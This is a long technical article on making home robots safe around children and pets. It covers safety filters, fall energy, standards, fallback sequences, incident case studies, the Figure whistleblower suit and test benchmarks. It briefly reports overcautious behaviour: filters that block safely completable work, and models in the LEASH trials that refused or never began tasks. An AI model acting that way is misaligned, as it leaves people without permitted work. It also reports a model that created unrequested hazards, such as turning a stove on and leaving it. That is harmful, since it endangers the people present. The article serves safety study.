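**Verified backups.** Engineers can start instead from a manoeuvre they trust, such as braking to a standstill. It counts as a backup only if it takes the robot from any nearby state to a known safe region without an accident and keeps it there. In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates one more step of the task followed by the whole backup. If the simulated robot stays safe throughout, the real robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the backup it checked earlier. Another method, gatekeeper, looks for the longest time the robot can continue the task before it must switch to the backup, so it interrupts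 the task less often.

These filters guarantee that the robot always has a backup action that it has already checked. Kim and colleagues point out that the filters can be overcautious because they test whether the backup is safe rather than whether the task is. If the backup is to put a mug of tea on the nearest table, for example, the filter might stop the robot from entering a hallway with no table, even though it could have carried the tea through safely.

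A quick stop that engineers verified with the robot's hands empty may throw tea over somebody when it is carrying a cup. If the fallback is a step backwards, a cat can lie down behind the robot after it has checked that the space is clear. A maker could verify separate fallbacks for empty hands, heavy loads and open liquids, and have the robot use the most demanding one until it knows what it is carrying. Wrist sensors can weigh a load even if the camera can't identify it.

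The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists other things a filter needs, including recent information about the robot's surroundings and a fallback for when the filter's calculation finds no answer. In a home, that could happen when the robot is carrying a full mug with a toddler in front of it and a cat behind it.

### Robots that can fall over

A 30 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres releases

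$$E = mgh = 30 \times 9.81 \times 0.7 \approx 206 \text{ joules}$$

(here $h$ is the drop). That is almost 14 times the energy the same robot has when it walks at 1 metre a second. If it toppled like a rigid pole 1.4 metres tall, its head would hit the floor at about 6.4 metres a second. Walking more slowly would hardly reduce the energy of the fall, but crouching so that the centre of mass has only 0.4 metres to fall would reduce it to 118 joules.

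A balancing robot needs its motors in order to stop. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) study when a fallback can bring a humanoid to a stable standing posture, with both feet on the ground and its arms raised beside its body. They triggered the fallback from many different states in simulation and recorded whether the robot reached the posture without falling or hitting anything. They then trained a neural network to estimate the chance of success from a given state. Because most states were easy to stop from, they concentrated later simulations on the borderline ones.

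Engineers can use the network to predict whether an emergency stop would work at a given moment, and the network can also trigger one while the robot still has a good chance of staying upright. Sun and colleagues tried it on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, but they limited the method to a known task and environment, and a home full of toys and pets is not a known environment. The robot also needs powered motors to stay standing, so this would be a category 2 stop under IEC 60204-1, and the robot would still have to sit or lie down before it switched off.

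If the robot can't stay upright, it can fall less heavily. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping policy and two estimates of whether the policy would succeed. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable over several recent readings. Otherwise, it switches its joints to damping, which makes them resist movement, and lets itself fall.

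In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 metres a second, which would include most housework, but became unreliable at around 2 to 3 metres a second.

The check that decided when to attempt a stop was much more cautious. Long and colleagues report that it approved 3.89% of the stops that would fail, and that 99.78% of its approvals were correct. If both figures describe the same starting positions, it approved only about 65% of the stops that would have worked. In the other third or so, the robot would have let itself fall when it could have stayed on its feet.

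Whether that is too cautious depends on how harmful each outcome is. Let $p$ be the chance that an upright stop succeeds, $U$ the harm if it fails and the robot crashes down, and $F$ the harm of a damped fall. Trying to stay upright is better if

$$(1-p)\,U < F.$$

Their calibration set the threshold for $p$ at 90%, which would suit a robot if a crash did ten times as much harm as a damped fall. If a crash is only twice as harmful, the robot should try to recover whenever its chance of success is better than even. If the robot is beside a toddler, a damped fall could be nearly as harmful as a crash, because the robot would still land on the child.

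The check also has no information about the toddler, because it uses measurements of the robot's own movement and posture and no map of the surroundings. It does not include the positions of the robot's arms either. A maker would have to add a way to choose the direction of the fall and account for a heavy basket in the robot's hands.

### Standards for balancing robots

The IEEE study group regards stability as a main barrier to using humanoids around people. The average humanoid in the database it used weighs 66 kg and is 163 centimetres tall. Such a robot would release about 450 joules in a 0.7-metre drop. The group also warns that a humanoid weighing over 60 kg could trap a pet or toddler underneath it.

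The group found that most robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stable by itself. An ordinary arm is conventionally considered safe when its power is off and its joints are locked, but a humanoid locked in mid-step may topple. Safety standards also typically require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but a humanoid may have to take a step or swing an arm to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone.

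Engineers usually rate a safety function by how often its components fail dangerously per hour. This measure suits a switch or a brake, but a humanoid can fall over on a loose rug even when every component is working. Prather and Keller report that no standard test methods exist for checking whether a balance function is good enough, so each maker has to prove safety in its own way. The group recommends tests in which the robot carries loads, recovers from pushes and walks on uneven ground. It also suggests designs with soft contact points, a low centre of gravity or airbags.

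One of its examples is a zone around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height. If a person enters, the robot puts both feet on the ground and stays almost motionless, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. The group offers this as an illustration rather than a recommendation. In a home, this rule would protect people quite well but stop most of the housework, because the zone around a 163-centimetre-tall robot covers more than 8 square metres, a large part of many living rooms. The robot might also have no safe direction to fall if a toddler were on one side and a cat on the other.

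ISO is writing a standard for balancing robots, but not for those in homes. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) covers robots that move on legs, wheels or by other means and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, so it would not cover a fully teleoperated humanoid.

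In June 2026, the document was still a committee draft under consultation. Work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group. On that schedule, ISO would publish it around mid-2028.

ISO 13482 is the remaining standard for household humanoids. Under its 2014 edition, makers must minimise the risk of overturning and falling, but the study group found that it relies on stability tests for wheelchairs and doesn't address robots that balance themselves. A company selling a home humanoid can borrow ideas from the industrial draft, but complying with it wouldn't show that the robot is safe around a toddler.

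### Choosing a response

A robot needs more than one fallback because any of them can cause harm in the wrong situation. The sequence below lists the most urgent conditions first. The robot should go through it again whenever something changes.

| Condition, in order | Response |
|---|---|
| The robot has lost control of its motors | Cut power, after lowering the body and load if it still can |
| It is squeezing or trapping someone | Release the pressure, and cut power only if that would loosen the joints |
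| It could hit someone unless it brakes now | Brake as hard as the load and its balance allow, then hold still |
| It is holding something that could hurt someone | Set it down on a stable surface, out of a child's reach |
| It is standing where it could fall on someone or block their way | Retreat slowly through space it has just checked |
| Another route leaves enough stopping distance | Reroute |
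| It can stop within the clear space ahead | Continue slowly |
| None of these applies | Hold still and ask for help |

Suppose a toddler runs in while the robot is carrying tea. The robot brakes, tilting the mug to keep the tea in, and stands still. It then sets the mug down at the back of a high sideboard. By now the toddler is hugging the robot's leg, so the robot can't retreat without dragging or tripping the child. It keeps both feet on the floor and calls an adult.

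Holding still comes last because it is right only when a delay won't harm the robot, its load or the people around it. Even so, it will be the most common response for a slow robot with empty hands.

The sequence depends on the robot detecting the condition. If it doesn't detect that it is squeezing a cat, it won't know to let go, so the limits on its grip still matter.

### When to start again

After a brief protective stop, the robot can restart by itself if a new check shows that the cause has gone. The distance required for restarting should be greater than the one that triggered the stop. For example, the robot might stop when a toddler comes within 1.5 metres and restart once the child has been more than 2 metres away for five seconds. With a single distance for both, a toddler moving back and forth across that line would make the robot start and stop repeatedly. *Physical AI* similarly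 calls for rules that return control to the task without compromising safety or causing excessive switching.

Before moving again after a stop, the robot should check its balance, its grip and the floor around its feet, where a cat may have settled. It should also make a new plan instead of finishing the interrupted movement. Tsai and colleagues warn that an approval given before an interruption may no longer be valid. The robot's first movements should be slow.

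If the robot has hit someone, trapped something, fallen or stopped for an unknown reason, an adult in the room should inspect it before it restarts, because a remote operator's cameras may not show what is underneath it. After an emergency stop, the robot should restart only when someone has released the button and then given a separate command. It should also need a command to restart after a power cut, or it could start moving when the electricity comes back and nobody is at home.

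When an alarm stops, that is only weak evidence that its cause is gone. A trapped cat may keep still, and some automatic litter boxes have started moving again after stopping. If a robot stops for a cat and can't tell where the cat went, it should assume the cat is still there until it finds the cat or someone checks.

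## Learning from incidents

After someone has freed the cat or picked up the child, the maker needs to find out what went wrong so that it can fix the same fault in every other robot it has sold. Anyone judging the robot from outside needs to know as well, but often has only a short video and a few news stories. Five questions help with either kind of evidence:

1. What had someone told the machine to do?
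2. What could the machine sense?
3. Which protection should have acted?
4. What did the fallback do?
5. What changed afterwards?

Each answer needs a label for how well it is supported. A fact is *established* if a recording shows it, both sides accept it, or a court or investigator has confirmed it. It is *reported* if a news outlet passes it on from a witness or another outlet and nobody has disputed it. It is *alleged* if it comes from one side of a dispute. Without these labels, a claim can look established just because many outlets have repeated it.

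### The robot that kicked a boy

In early June 2026, a humanoid robot that Chinese media identified as a Unitree G1 kicked a small boy in the stomach at an event in Xinjiang, China. According to *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), the robot was giving a martial-arts performance at an amusement park, and people program the moves for such shows in advance. The boy leaned in close while it was doing a spinning kick. The robot probably did not go rogue, although the video spread under the title "Robot goes rogue and kicks child" (*Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event*, Zwiezen, 2026).

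| Question | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Perform a programmed martial-arts routine | Reported |
| Sensing | Unclear whether the routine used any sensor to check for people | None either way |
| Protection | Nothing kept the boy out of reach of the robot's foot | Established by the video |
| Fallback | The robot backed away, but the boy's mother said staff were "slow to react" | Video for the robot, reported for the staff |
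| Change | No new precaution announced in these news stories | None |

The robot may therefore have done exactly what its programmers wanted while a child was in the way. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) has a subheading in which engineers say the robot was working "as intended", but the article doesn't name or quote any engineer. The explanation is plausible, but it has no visible source, so it shouldn't count even as reported.

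Better perception might not have helped much, because a humanoid that stops abruptly while spinning on one foot could fall on the child instead. Suppose the foot reaches 0.7 metres, the kick takes 0.6 seconds and the robot can't safely interrupt it. A child running at 1.5 metres a second covers 0.9 metres in that time, so nobody should be within 1.6 metres when the kick begins. A rope two metres from the robot would have protected the boy as long as he stayed behind it, even if the robot didn't recognise him. Homes don't have such barriers, and home robots have little need for spinning kicks, but the same calculation applies to any fast movement that a robot can't interrupt.

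The injury is harder to judge than it appears from the news stories. Lim gives the G1's kicking force as about 100 newtons and compares it with the impact of a 10 kg object, but 100 newtons is roughly the weight of a 10 kg object at rest. The number may come from confusing force with torque, because Prada quotes a Futurism report that the robot's joints can produce over 100 newton metres. That torque would give a steady push of about 170 newtons at the end of a leg 0.6 metres long.

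A kick is a collision, though, so its force depends mainly on the speed and mass of the leg. In the two-mass model behind the industrial contact limits, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{k\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}}.$$

If 2 kg of moving leg hits an 18 kg boy at 3 metres per second, and his flesh has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 400 newtons. These inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that the motor's torque is a poor guide to how hard the robot kicked him.

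All three articles report that the boy escaped serious injury, but they are not three separate confirmations. Zwiezen relied on Futurism and Shanghai Daily, Prada drew on Futurism, and Lim cited Yonhap. All the reports could go back to one statement by someone at the park.

A similar incident had reportedly happened before, which is the most useful detail for a maker. Lim writes that in March a G1 swung its arm during a dance and injured a child at a festival in Shanxi Province. By June, anyone staging a show with this robot could have foreseen that children would come too close. Staff may not be able to intervene quickly. Zwiezen also covered a dancing robot in a Californian restaurant that three staff had to restrain, which suggests that they had no working stop button within reach or didn't know how to use it.

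### Litter boxes that closed on cats

In July 2024, Carli Jay said on TikTok that her automatic litter box had closed on her cat Mochi's neck during the night, killing the cat. The Daily Dot's *‘There is a reason the Litter Robot is 1K’* quotes her account. The box was new and came with an app that told her when Mochi had used it. Jay said the box "definitely had a sensor", detected Mochi in front of it and "would constantly stop".

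The litter box's task was to clean itself, and its sensor should have stopped it while the cat was in the way. If Jay's account is right, the sensor had worked at least some of the time before it failed. No backup kept the door from closing hard enough to kill. Neither the Daily Dot nor Kinship's *A Woman Says an Automatic Litter Box Killed Her Cat* includes an engineer's examination of the box, so the cause remains unknown.

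The owner had no way to tell whether the constant stopping meant that the sensor was working or that it was faulty and losing track of the cat. The app's records might have shown which, and a maker that studied them could have spotted the problem before anyone's cat died.

Kinship warns that kittens are often too light to trigger the sensors that should stop a cleaning cycle. A litter box that runs whenever it detects no cat will run with an undetected kitten inside. A safer box would start only when two different sensors both indicate that the drum is empty, and its motor would be too weak to injure a cat if both were wrong. The map that treats unseen space as blocked follows the same principle of requiring evidence that a space is clear before moving.

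How long the box waits after a stop matters too. One commenter quoted by the Daily Dot had a box that stayed still for about ten minutes after detecting motion, unless someone restarted it by hand. That gives a curious cat time to wander off, whereas a pause of a few seconds may not. But no timer protects a trapped cat, which will still be there when the box restarts.

Unnecessary stops are a nuisance, like any false alarm. In a video cited by Kinship, a YouTube reviewer known as One Man Five Cats reported that the chief executive of another brand, Popur, said he had left out automatic shut-offs because he found it annoying when litter boxes stopped mid-cycle. This is one critic's account of what the executive said, but if it is accurate, he chose badly. An owner can press a button to restart a stopped box, and a litter box left dirty for one night is a far smaller harm than a dead cat.

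The aftermath is an even better reason to distrust public records. One Man Five Cats reported that the seller, Amztoy, settled with Jay, paying her and agreeing to take the product off Amazon if she deleted her videos and review. Her husband reportedly couldn't delete the review, so he rewrote it. The original warned buyers that the machine had killed the family's cat, but the new one called it a "Good machine with cute ears", so anyone counting incidents from reviews would miss the death.

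The design stayed on sale after one listing was removed. Amztoy only branded and sold the box, according to the same reviewer, and other sellers offered similar ones under different names on Wayfair, eBay and Temu. He reported three more cat deaths, and Kinship found Amazon reviews under another brand name in which buyers blamed the product for killing cats. These deaths are unconfirmed, but they are a good reason to look for the factory that makes the boxes, because otherwise each seller can treat a death as an isolated case.

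A software fix can miss machines in much the same way. Robots already boxed in a warehouse will still have the old version when customers unpack them, perhaps months after the maker has fixed the fault. If the fault could kill someone, the maker should block the first cleaning cycle until the owner has installed the update.

### A sleeping woman and a running toddler

Two older cases involve machines much simpler than today's humanoids. In early 2015, news outlets reported that a robot vacuum in South Korea had caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor and that emergency workers had to free her. The vacuum was meant to pick up whatever lay on the floor, which normally includes hair, and loose hair is far too light to push in a bumper.

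The safeguard in the brush should have acted. A motor that cuts out when something pulls against it limits the injury even if the robot can't tell a person from a carpet. The hair may still be wound around the brush after the power cuts, so the owner also needs a quick way to release it. Many Koreans sleep on the floor, but a design team that pictured people only standing or on furniture could easily have left this out of its hazard analysis.

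In July 2016, a Knightscope security robot collided with a toddler at a shopping centre in California. Both sides accepted that the collision happened but disagreed about how. The boy's mother said the robot had knocked him down and run over his foot. Knightscope apologised, but said the robot had swerved to avoid him and that he had run into it.

The two accounts would require different repairs. If the mother was right, the robot failed to detect the boy or failed to stop for him. If Knightscope was right, the robot detected him and swerved, but this didn't work because a toddler may change direction at the same moment, so standing still might have been better. An engineer who accepted either account without checking could spend months fixing the wrong part.

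A recording could settle a dispute over an incident, but the maker usually holds it. A home robot should save the last several seconds of sensor data and motor commands whenever it hits something, falls or makes a protective stop, along with its software version and what it was carrying. It can overwrite everything else, which would limit how much of a family's life it keeps. After a serious injury, someone independent of the maker should be able to read the saved data.

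### The safety engineer's case against Figure

A company's staff may see its robot nearly hurt a colleague before it hurts a customer. Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure's head of product safety, alleges that the company handled such warnings badly and fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. He sued on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in northern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed him for "poor performance" and called his allegations "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court.

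The allegation that drew the headlines came from impact tests Gruendel ran on Figure 02, a model the company had used in a car factory. According to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Gruendel claimed that the robot hit with twenty times the force that causes pain, and estimated that it could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

Converting the first claim into newtons requires knowing which pain threshold he used. Twenty times the industrial limit of 140 newtons for slow contact would be 2,800 newtons, or 5,600 with the doubled limit for short impacts. The measured force also depends on how fast the robot was moving and which part of it struck the sensor. Figure has since introduced Figure 03, its model for household chores, so someone would have to repeat the tests on that robot before applying the results to homes.

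A second allegation bears more directly on whether software can limit a strong robot's force. Gruendel says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, left a gash about 6 millimetres deep in its steel door and narrowly missed an employee. If that happened, whatever normally limited the robot's movements also failed. It also shows why near misses deserve the same investigation as injuries, since the same fault could have injured the employee if they had been standing a step closer.

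DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports Gruendel's allegation that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents or near misses. According to Landymore, Gruendel set up a survey in which workers could report them anonymously, but some started bringing their concerns straight to him. His regular safety meetings allegedly went from weekly to quarterly. A company that learns about near misses mainly through one engineer will lose much of that knowledge when the engineer leaves.

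The dispute also involves the emergency stop. According to DDG, a law firm, Gruendel recommended keeping a certified one. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blogger's reading of the complaint, adds that Figure allegedly dropped the stop's certification and let staff stand near robots without the required barriers, training or reliable stop controls. An uncertified button may still work, but certification means that someone has checked it against a standard. This matters because people rarely press the button until they badly need it.

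He also accuses the chief engineer of removing a safety feature because he disliked how it looked. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025), citing CNBC, reports his further claim that Figure "gutted" a safety plan after it had helped win over two investors. If a maker can drop a safety commitment once it has investors' money, a safety plan on its website is weak evidence about the robot it eventually sells.

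The evidence about the dismissal is mixed. Kalil reports that Gruendel received a raise and a positive review only weeks earlier, and that the reason Figure gave him at the time was a "change in business direction", not poor performance. However, Gruendel had praised the company's "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn in June 2025, though that post was about its battery. An employee may also be right about a hazard and still perform poorly.

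The court may never decide how dangerous the robots were. DDG explains that California protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and presumes retaliation if the employer fires them within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions. The employer can try to rebut that presumption. Gruendel could therefore win even if his force estimate is too high, or lose because Figure shows it had other reasons to fire him. The parties could also settle without resolving any of the technical questions.

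No claim had been tested at trial by 6 December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Until one is, the case is mainly useful for suggesting questions to ask any maker of home humanoids: how many near misses it recorded last year, whether its safety team can block a release, and who tested the emergency stop and on which version of the robot.

### What public incident systems record

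Consumers can report an injury or a hazard to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission through its website, SaferProducts.gov. Companies must tell the commission about defects that could create a substantial risk of injury. The commission also collects records from a sample of hospital emergency departments and uses them to estimate how many people each type of product injures across the country.

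The commission exists to protect people, so pets mostly fall outside these figures. A cat hurt by a litter box goes to a vet, and the hospital sample doesn't include vets. The owner should still report the injury, because a door that can close on a cat's neck might also close on a toddler's arm, which is a hazard the commission can act on. Jay pointed out this risk to toddlers when she mentioned her two-year-old daughter.

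Safety Gate is the European Union's alert system for dangerous non-food products. National authorities use it to tell one another about a product, its risks and what they have done about it, such as ordering a recall. It records official action rather than counting accidents. An authority can issue an alert after a laboratory test even if nobody has been hurt, and an accident that no authority investigates won't appear. The system also concentrates on risks to people, so it is a poor source of data on cat deaths.

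The AI Incident Database covers alleged harm and near harm to people, property and the environment when an AI system is involved. A cat's death could qualify, at least as harm to property. But the database relies heavily on news reports, and its editors have to decide what counts as AI. The G1's kick may have come from a fixed routine, and a litter box may contain only a timer and a weight sensor. The database can therefore omit a harmful machine because it was too simple to count as AI or because nobody filmed the incident.

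None of these systems would reliably record an incident like the hearing aid in the toy basket, because nobody goes to hospital, no authority orders a recall and no journalist writes about it. The maker has to hear about it from customers, which will only happen if reporting a lost or damaged object is easy.

### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

To compare two robots, a buyer needs to know how often each one hurts somebody per hour of use. If $n$ people report injuries, $q$ is the share of injuries that get reported, $N$ is the number of robots in use and $h$ is the average number of hours each one has worked, then the estimated rate is

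$$\lambda = \frac{n}{q\,N\,h}.$$

News stories and databases usually give only $n$, the number of incidents. Suppose that in one year there are ten reports of injuries from 30 million robot vacuums that each run for 200 hours, and one report from 1,000 humanoids that each work for 500 hours. The vacuums have ten times as many reports, but they have run for 6 billion hours and the humanoids for only 500,000, so the humanoids' rate of reported injuries per hour is 1,200 times as high.

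That comparison ignores differences in how often people report each kind of injury. A humanoid that hits a child makes international news, while few people report that a vacuum bruised their ankle. If people report half of humanoid injuries but only one in 1,000 vacuum injuries, the humanoids' true injury rate is just 2.4 times the vacuums'. All these numbers are invented, but readers of real incident lists have to guess the same missing figures.

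Similarly, one owner's account and three further reports of cat deaths don't establish whether the box kills a cat in one home in a thousand or one in a million, because the number of boxes sold under all those brands is unknown. This evidence still justifies taking the box off the market. A regulator doesn't need a precise rate to act on a door that can strangle a cat, especially when a weaker motor would remove the hazard.

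Makers can calculate a rate much more easily, because a robot can log its own working hours. They should publish those hours with the number of injuries to people, injuries to pets, damaged possessions, protective stops and rescues by a remote operator. A rise in protective stops could mean that the robot is getting into trouble more often, or that an update has made it better at detecting trouble. Separate totals for each software version would help, because hours recorded before a major update are weaker evidence about how the robot behaves now.

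## Testing for homes the robot has not seen

An incident report comes too late for the person or pet in it, so a maker needs to find most faults before the robot reaches a customer. It can't test every home, but it can order its tests so that cheap, harmless ones come first:

1. Write scenarios from the hazards in the risk assessment and from past incidents.
2. Run them in simulation, and break parts of the simulated robot on purpose.
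3. Repeat the worst ones on a real robot, with dummies and harmless substitutes in place of toddlers, cats and hot tea.
4. Try the robot in unfamiliar homes while somebody supervises.
5. Release it to a few customers first and monitor what happens.

The maker should turn a surprise at any stage into a new test scenario. For example, if a cat in a supervised home jumps into the laundry basket the robot is carrying, the maker should add that event to the simulator before the next round of tests.

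### Changing one fact at a time

A robot that tidies a room without hurting the cat may have detected the cat or just been lucky. Tsai and colleagues propose paired tests to distinguish the two. In their lamp and glass pitcher example, the tester changes only whether the lamp's cord is caught around the pitcher's handle.

| With the cord free | With the cord caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
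| The robot moves the lamp | It frees the cord, asks for help or leaves the lamp | It took the cord into account |
| The robot moves the lamp | It drags the pitcher | It missed the cord or didn't predict the pull |
| The robot leaves the lamp | It leaves the lamp | It may refuse anything near glass |

The third robot never breaks a pitcher, so it would get a perfect score on a test that used only the dangerous version. One pair also isn't enough to rule out luck. A robot that ignores the cord but leaves the pitcher standing half the time would have about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row.

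A second test uses the paint-stained cloth example to check the robot's memory. The cloth is folded, so nobody can tell by looking whether it is clean. In one version, the robot has rinsed the cloth and checked it. In another, something interrupted the rinse. In a third, the task record lists the cloth as "cleaned", but nothing shows that it was checked. The tester then asks the robot to wipe some white fabric, records what it does, and separately measures the paint on both the cloth and the fabric.

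Both records are necessary. A robot can wipe the fabric as requested, and so complete its task, but still leave a smear. Or it can carelessly reuse an unchecked cloth and leave no smear because the interrupted rinse happened to be long enough. Tsai and colleagues would also move the cloth, add similar ones and give the robot another job in between, to see whether it still keeps track of the right cloth.

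A robot may fail some test pairs because it lacks a sensor, rather than because it decides badly. A dangerously hot glass can look the same as a cold one, so a robot with ordinary cameras may hand over both in the same way, however well its engineers have trained it. Tsai and colleagues have proposed these tests but not run them, so there are no scores yet to compare a new robot's results with.

### Breaking the robot in simulation

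FailBench, the simulator in which Nguyen and colleagues tested their failure-impact formula, can introduce 19 types of fault into a simulated robot while it works. Seven affect the motors and joints, for example by making a joint go limp or stick. Six affect sensors, including noise, slow drift and lost readings. Three affect the gripper, which can weaken, fail or jam, and three affect the power supply. Some faults start instantly and others develop gradually, and the tester can set each fault's severity and duration.

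FailBench changes the simulated motors and joints themselves, so when a shoulder fails, the whole arm falls under gravity. The simulator records what the arm hits and how hard. This helps test whether a robot that loses power beside a sofa would land on someone sitting there.

So far FailBench supports only some of the listed faults, including limp and loose joints, noisy and drifting sensors, and gripper failures. Nguyen and colleagues have published results only for dropped objects. The simulator comes with a wheeled robot, a wheeled robot with an arm, and a fixed arm, so the maker of a humanoid would have to add a model of its robot before testing falls.

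This stage belongs in a simulator because there are so many combinations. Combining 19 faults, four levels of severity, ten possible start times for each fault and 50 household scenarios gives 38,000 runs. At five minutes each, they would take a real robot more than 3,000 hours, and some would wreck it.

Most of those runs would probably be uneventful. Tsai and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from software testing, in which the tester keeps the variations that came closest to harm and varies them further. If the tea came within ten centimetres of the toddler in one run, the next runs might repeat it with a fuller mug or a slippery floor. They also recommend running chores one after another without resetting the room, because a gripper that touched raw chicken in the first chore is still dirty in the second.

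A search like this finds hazards but doesn't measure how common they are. A robot that causes harm in 30% of the scenarios that testers selected for being dangerous could cause harm far less often in ordinary housework.

### Answering questions about safety

Many robot safety tests do not involve moving a robot. The best known are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, which began with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). They test semantic safety, meaning whether a model can identify what makes a situation dangerous.

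*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. Its injury scenarios come from the sample of US emergency departments that the Consumer Product Safety Commission uses. In one, a three-year-old boy has a pill in his mouth that came from a grandmother's pill case. The model has to predict the likely injury, its severity and whether a proposed action would help.

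| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the likely injury from text | 319 scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| Judging the effect of an action, from text | The same scenarios | 74% for the best models |
| Pointing only to objects the robot can handle safely | 164 pairs of images and constraints | Models broke the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases |
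| Saying when it would be too late to intervene | 287 generated videos | One leading model was within half a second in 56% of videos |

The models date from September 2025, so current ones may well do better, but the drop from the first row to the others is more likely to remain relevant. A model can identify that a box might be too heavy for a robot and still point to that box when asked what the robot should lift.

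The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests decisions that a robot's planning model makes during a job. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new model also halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only once the area is clear. Making these decisions is much closer to what a home robot has to do than answering multiple-choice questions, but a robot that correctly decides to pick up a mug may still fail to grip it properly.

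*IS-Bench* (2025) tests planning in simulated homes where the robot's own actions can create a hazard. It has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) takes examples from it, such as pouring tea near a power strip and cooking tofu near a blanket. A run counts as a safe success only if the robot meets both the task goal and the safety goal.

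*EMBGuard* (2026) explains that IS-Bench checks some safety conditions before each action and others only at the end. If the robot pours the tea before moving the power strip, a check only at the end would miss the hazard, because the final scene looks safe even though a spill could have reached the strip during pouring.

The agents tested on IS-Bench lacked awareness of such hazards, according to the review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Prompting them to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. On another simulated test, SafeAgentBench, which has 450 hazardous household tasks, agents refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions.

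### Acting safely

Researchers find further problems when they examine robots' movements instead of their answers or plans. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that in SafeVLA-Bench, a set of simulated tests, more than a third of successful kitchen runs broke at least one safety rule. With some policies, more than half did, though breaking a rule doesn't always cause damage.

Failed runs can be harmful too, and a success rate does not measure that harm. *OGAM* (2026) gave 87 generated instructions to OpenVLA, an older open model, which completed none of the 24 that were feasible. In 13 of the 87 runs, it created a hazard nobody had requested, such as tipping over a wine bottle or dropping a bowl from a height. In one run, when told to "put the rack in the stove", it turned the stove on and left it.

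Behaviour can also change between a simulator and a real room. In *LEASH* (2026), four leading general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, each controlled a physical robot that had to move a cleaver around a person's hand in one scene and hand someone a small knife in another. No model completed either task safely, and in many trials the robot never began the movement. Yet GPT-6 Astra and one of the other models rarely declined such tasks in simulation.

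That caution is better than a cut hand, but it means a simulator can give the wrong idea of how useful, as well as how dangerous, a robot will be around people. A maker should therefore count unnecessary refusals separately from harm and from safe stops.

### Dummies and harmless substitutes

Physical trials can cause damage even when nobody is in the room. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that researchers stopped their real-robot tests of a leading AI model after its unsafe actions damaged the hardware. A test room needs a stop button that works independently of the robot's software, and an operator who has practised using it.

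Testers can use cool coloured water in place of hot tea and a padded moving block in place of a toddler. For the cat under the blanket, they could use a soft toy with a heating pad and a force sensor inside. The sensor shows whether the robot squeezes too hard, but the toy won't wake up and bolt as a real cat might. Cool water gives off no steam, so a robot that recognises hot drinks by their steam would treat it differently from hot tea. Testers could add artificial steam or, if the robot has a thermal sensor, feed the robot a false temperature reading.

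Tsai and colleagues recommend finding the robot's physical limits first. Testers vary the load, the floor's grip and the distance to the moving obstacle until they know when a safe stop is still possible. Then they test the robot on combinations it hasn't encountered, let it decide when to brake, and compare its decision with those limits. This distinguishes a robot that braked too late from one that could not have stopped safely whenever it braked.

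They add two rules about reporting. If a person steps in, the result counts as a rescue, not as a hazard the robot avoided by itself. A measurement such as 60 millilitres spilled or 90 newtons of force is not direct evidence of injury. Working out whether that spill would scald a toddler is a further step with its own uncertainty.

### Trials in unfamiliar homes

Companies and researchers have begun testing general-purpose robots in homes that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three such homes, and Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30. The largest recent study, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared five robot policies and three general AI models in September and October 2026.

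| System | Places | Amount of testing | What the score measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3 homes | 3 kitchens and 3 bedrooms | Roughly the share of steps completed |
| Helix 2.5 | 30 rented homes | 420 trials | Whole chores completed |
| Eight systems in RoboColosseum | 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories | 5,699 comparisons between two systems | Which system did better, plus success and progress |

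None of these scores separates harm to people or pets from failure at the task. Adults were present in at least two of the three studies, since Figure had people ready to intervene and RoboColosseum employs operators who reset the rooms and judge the runs. There is no evidence that toddlers or pets took part in any of the studies, so a robot could do very well in all three and still be unsafe around them.

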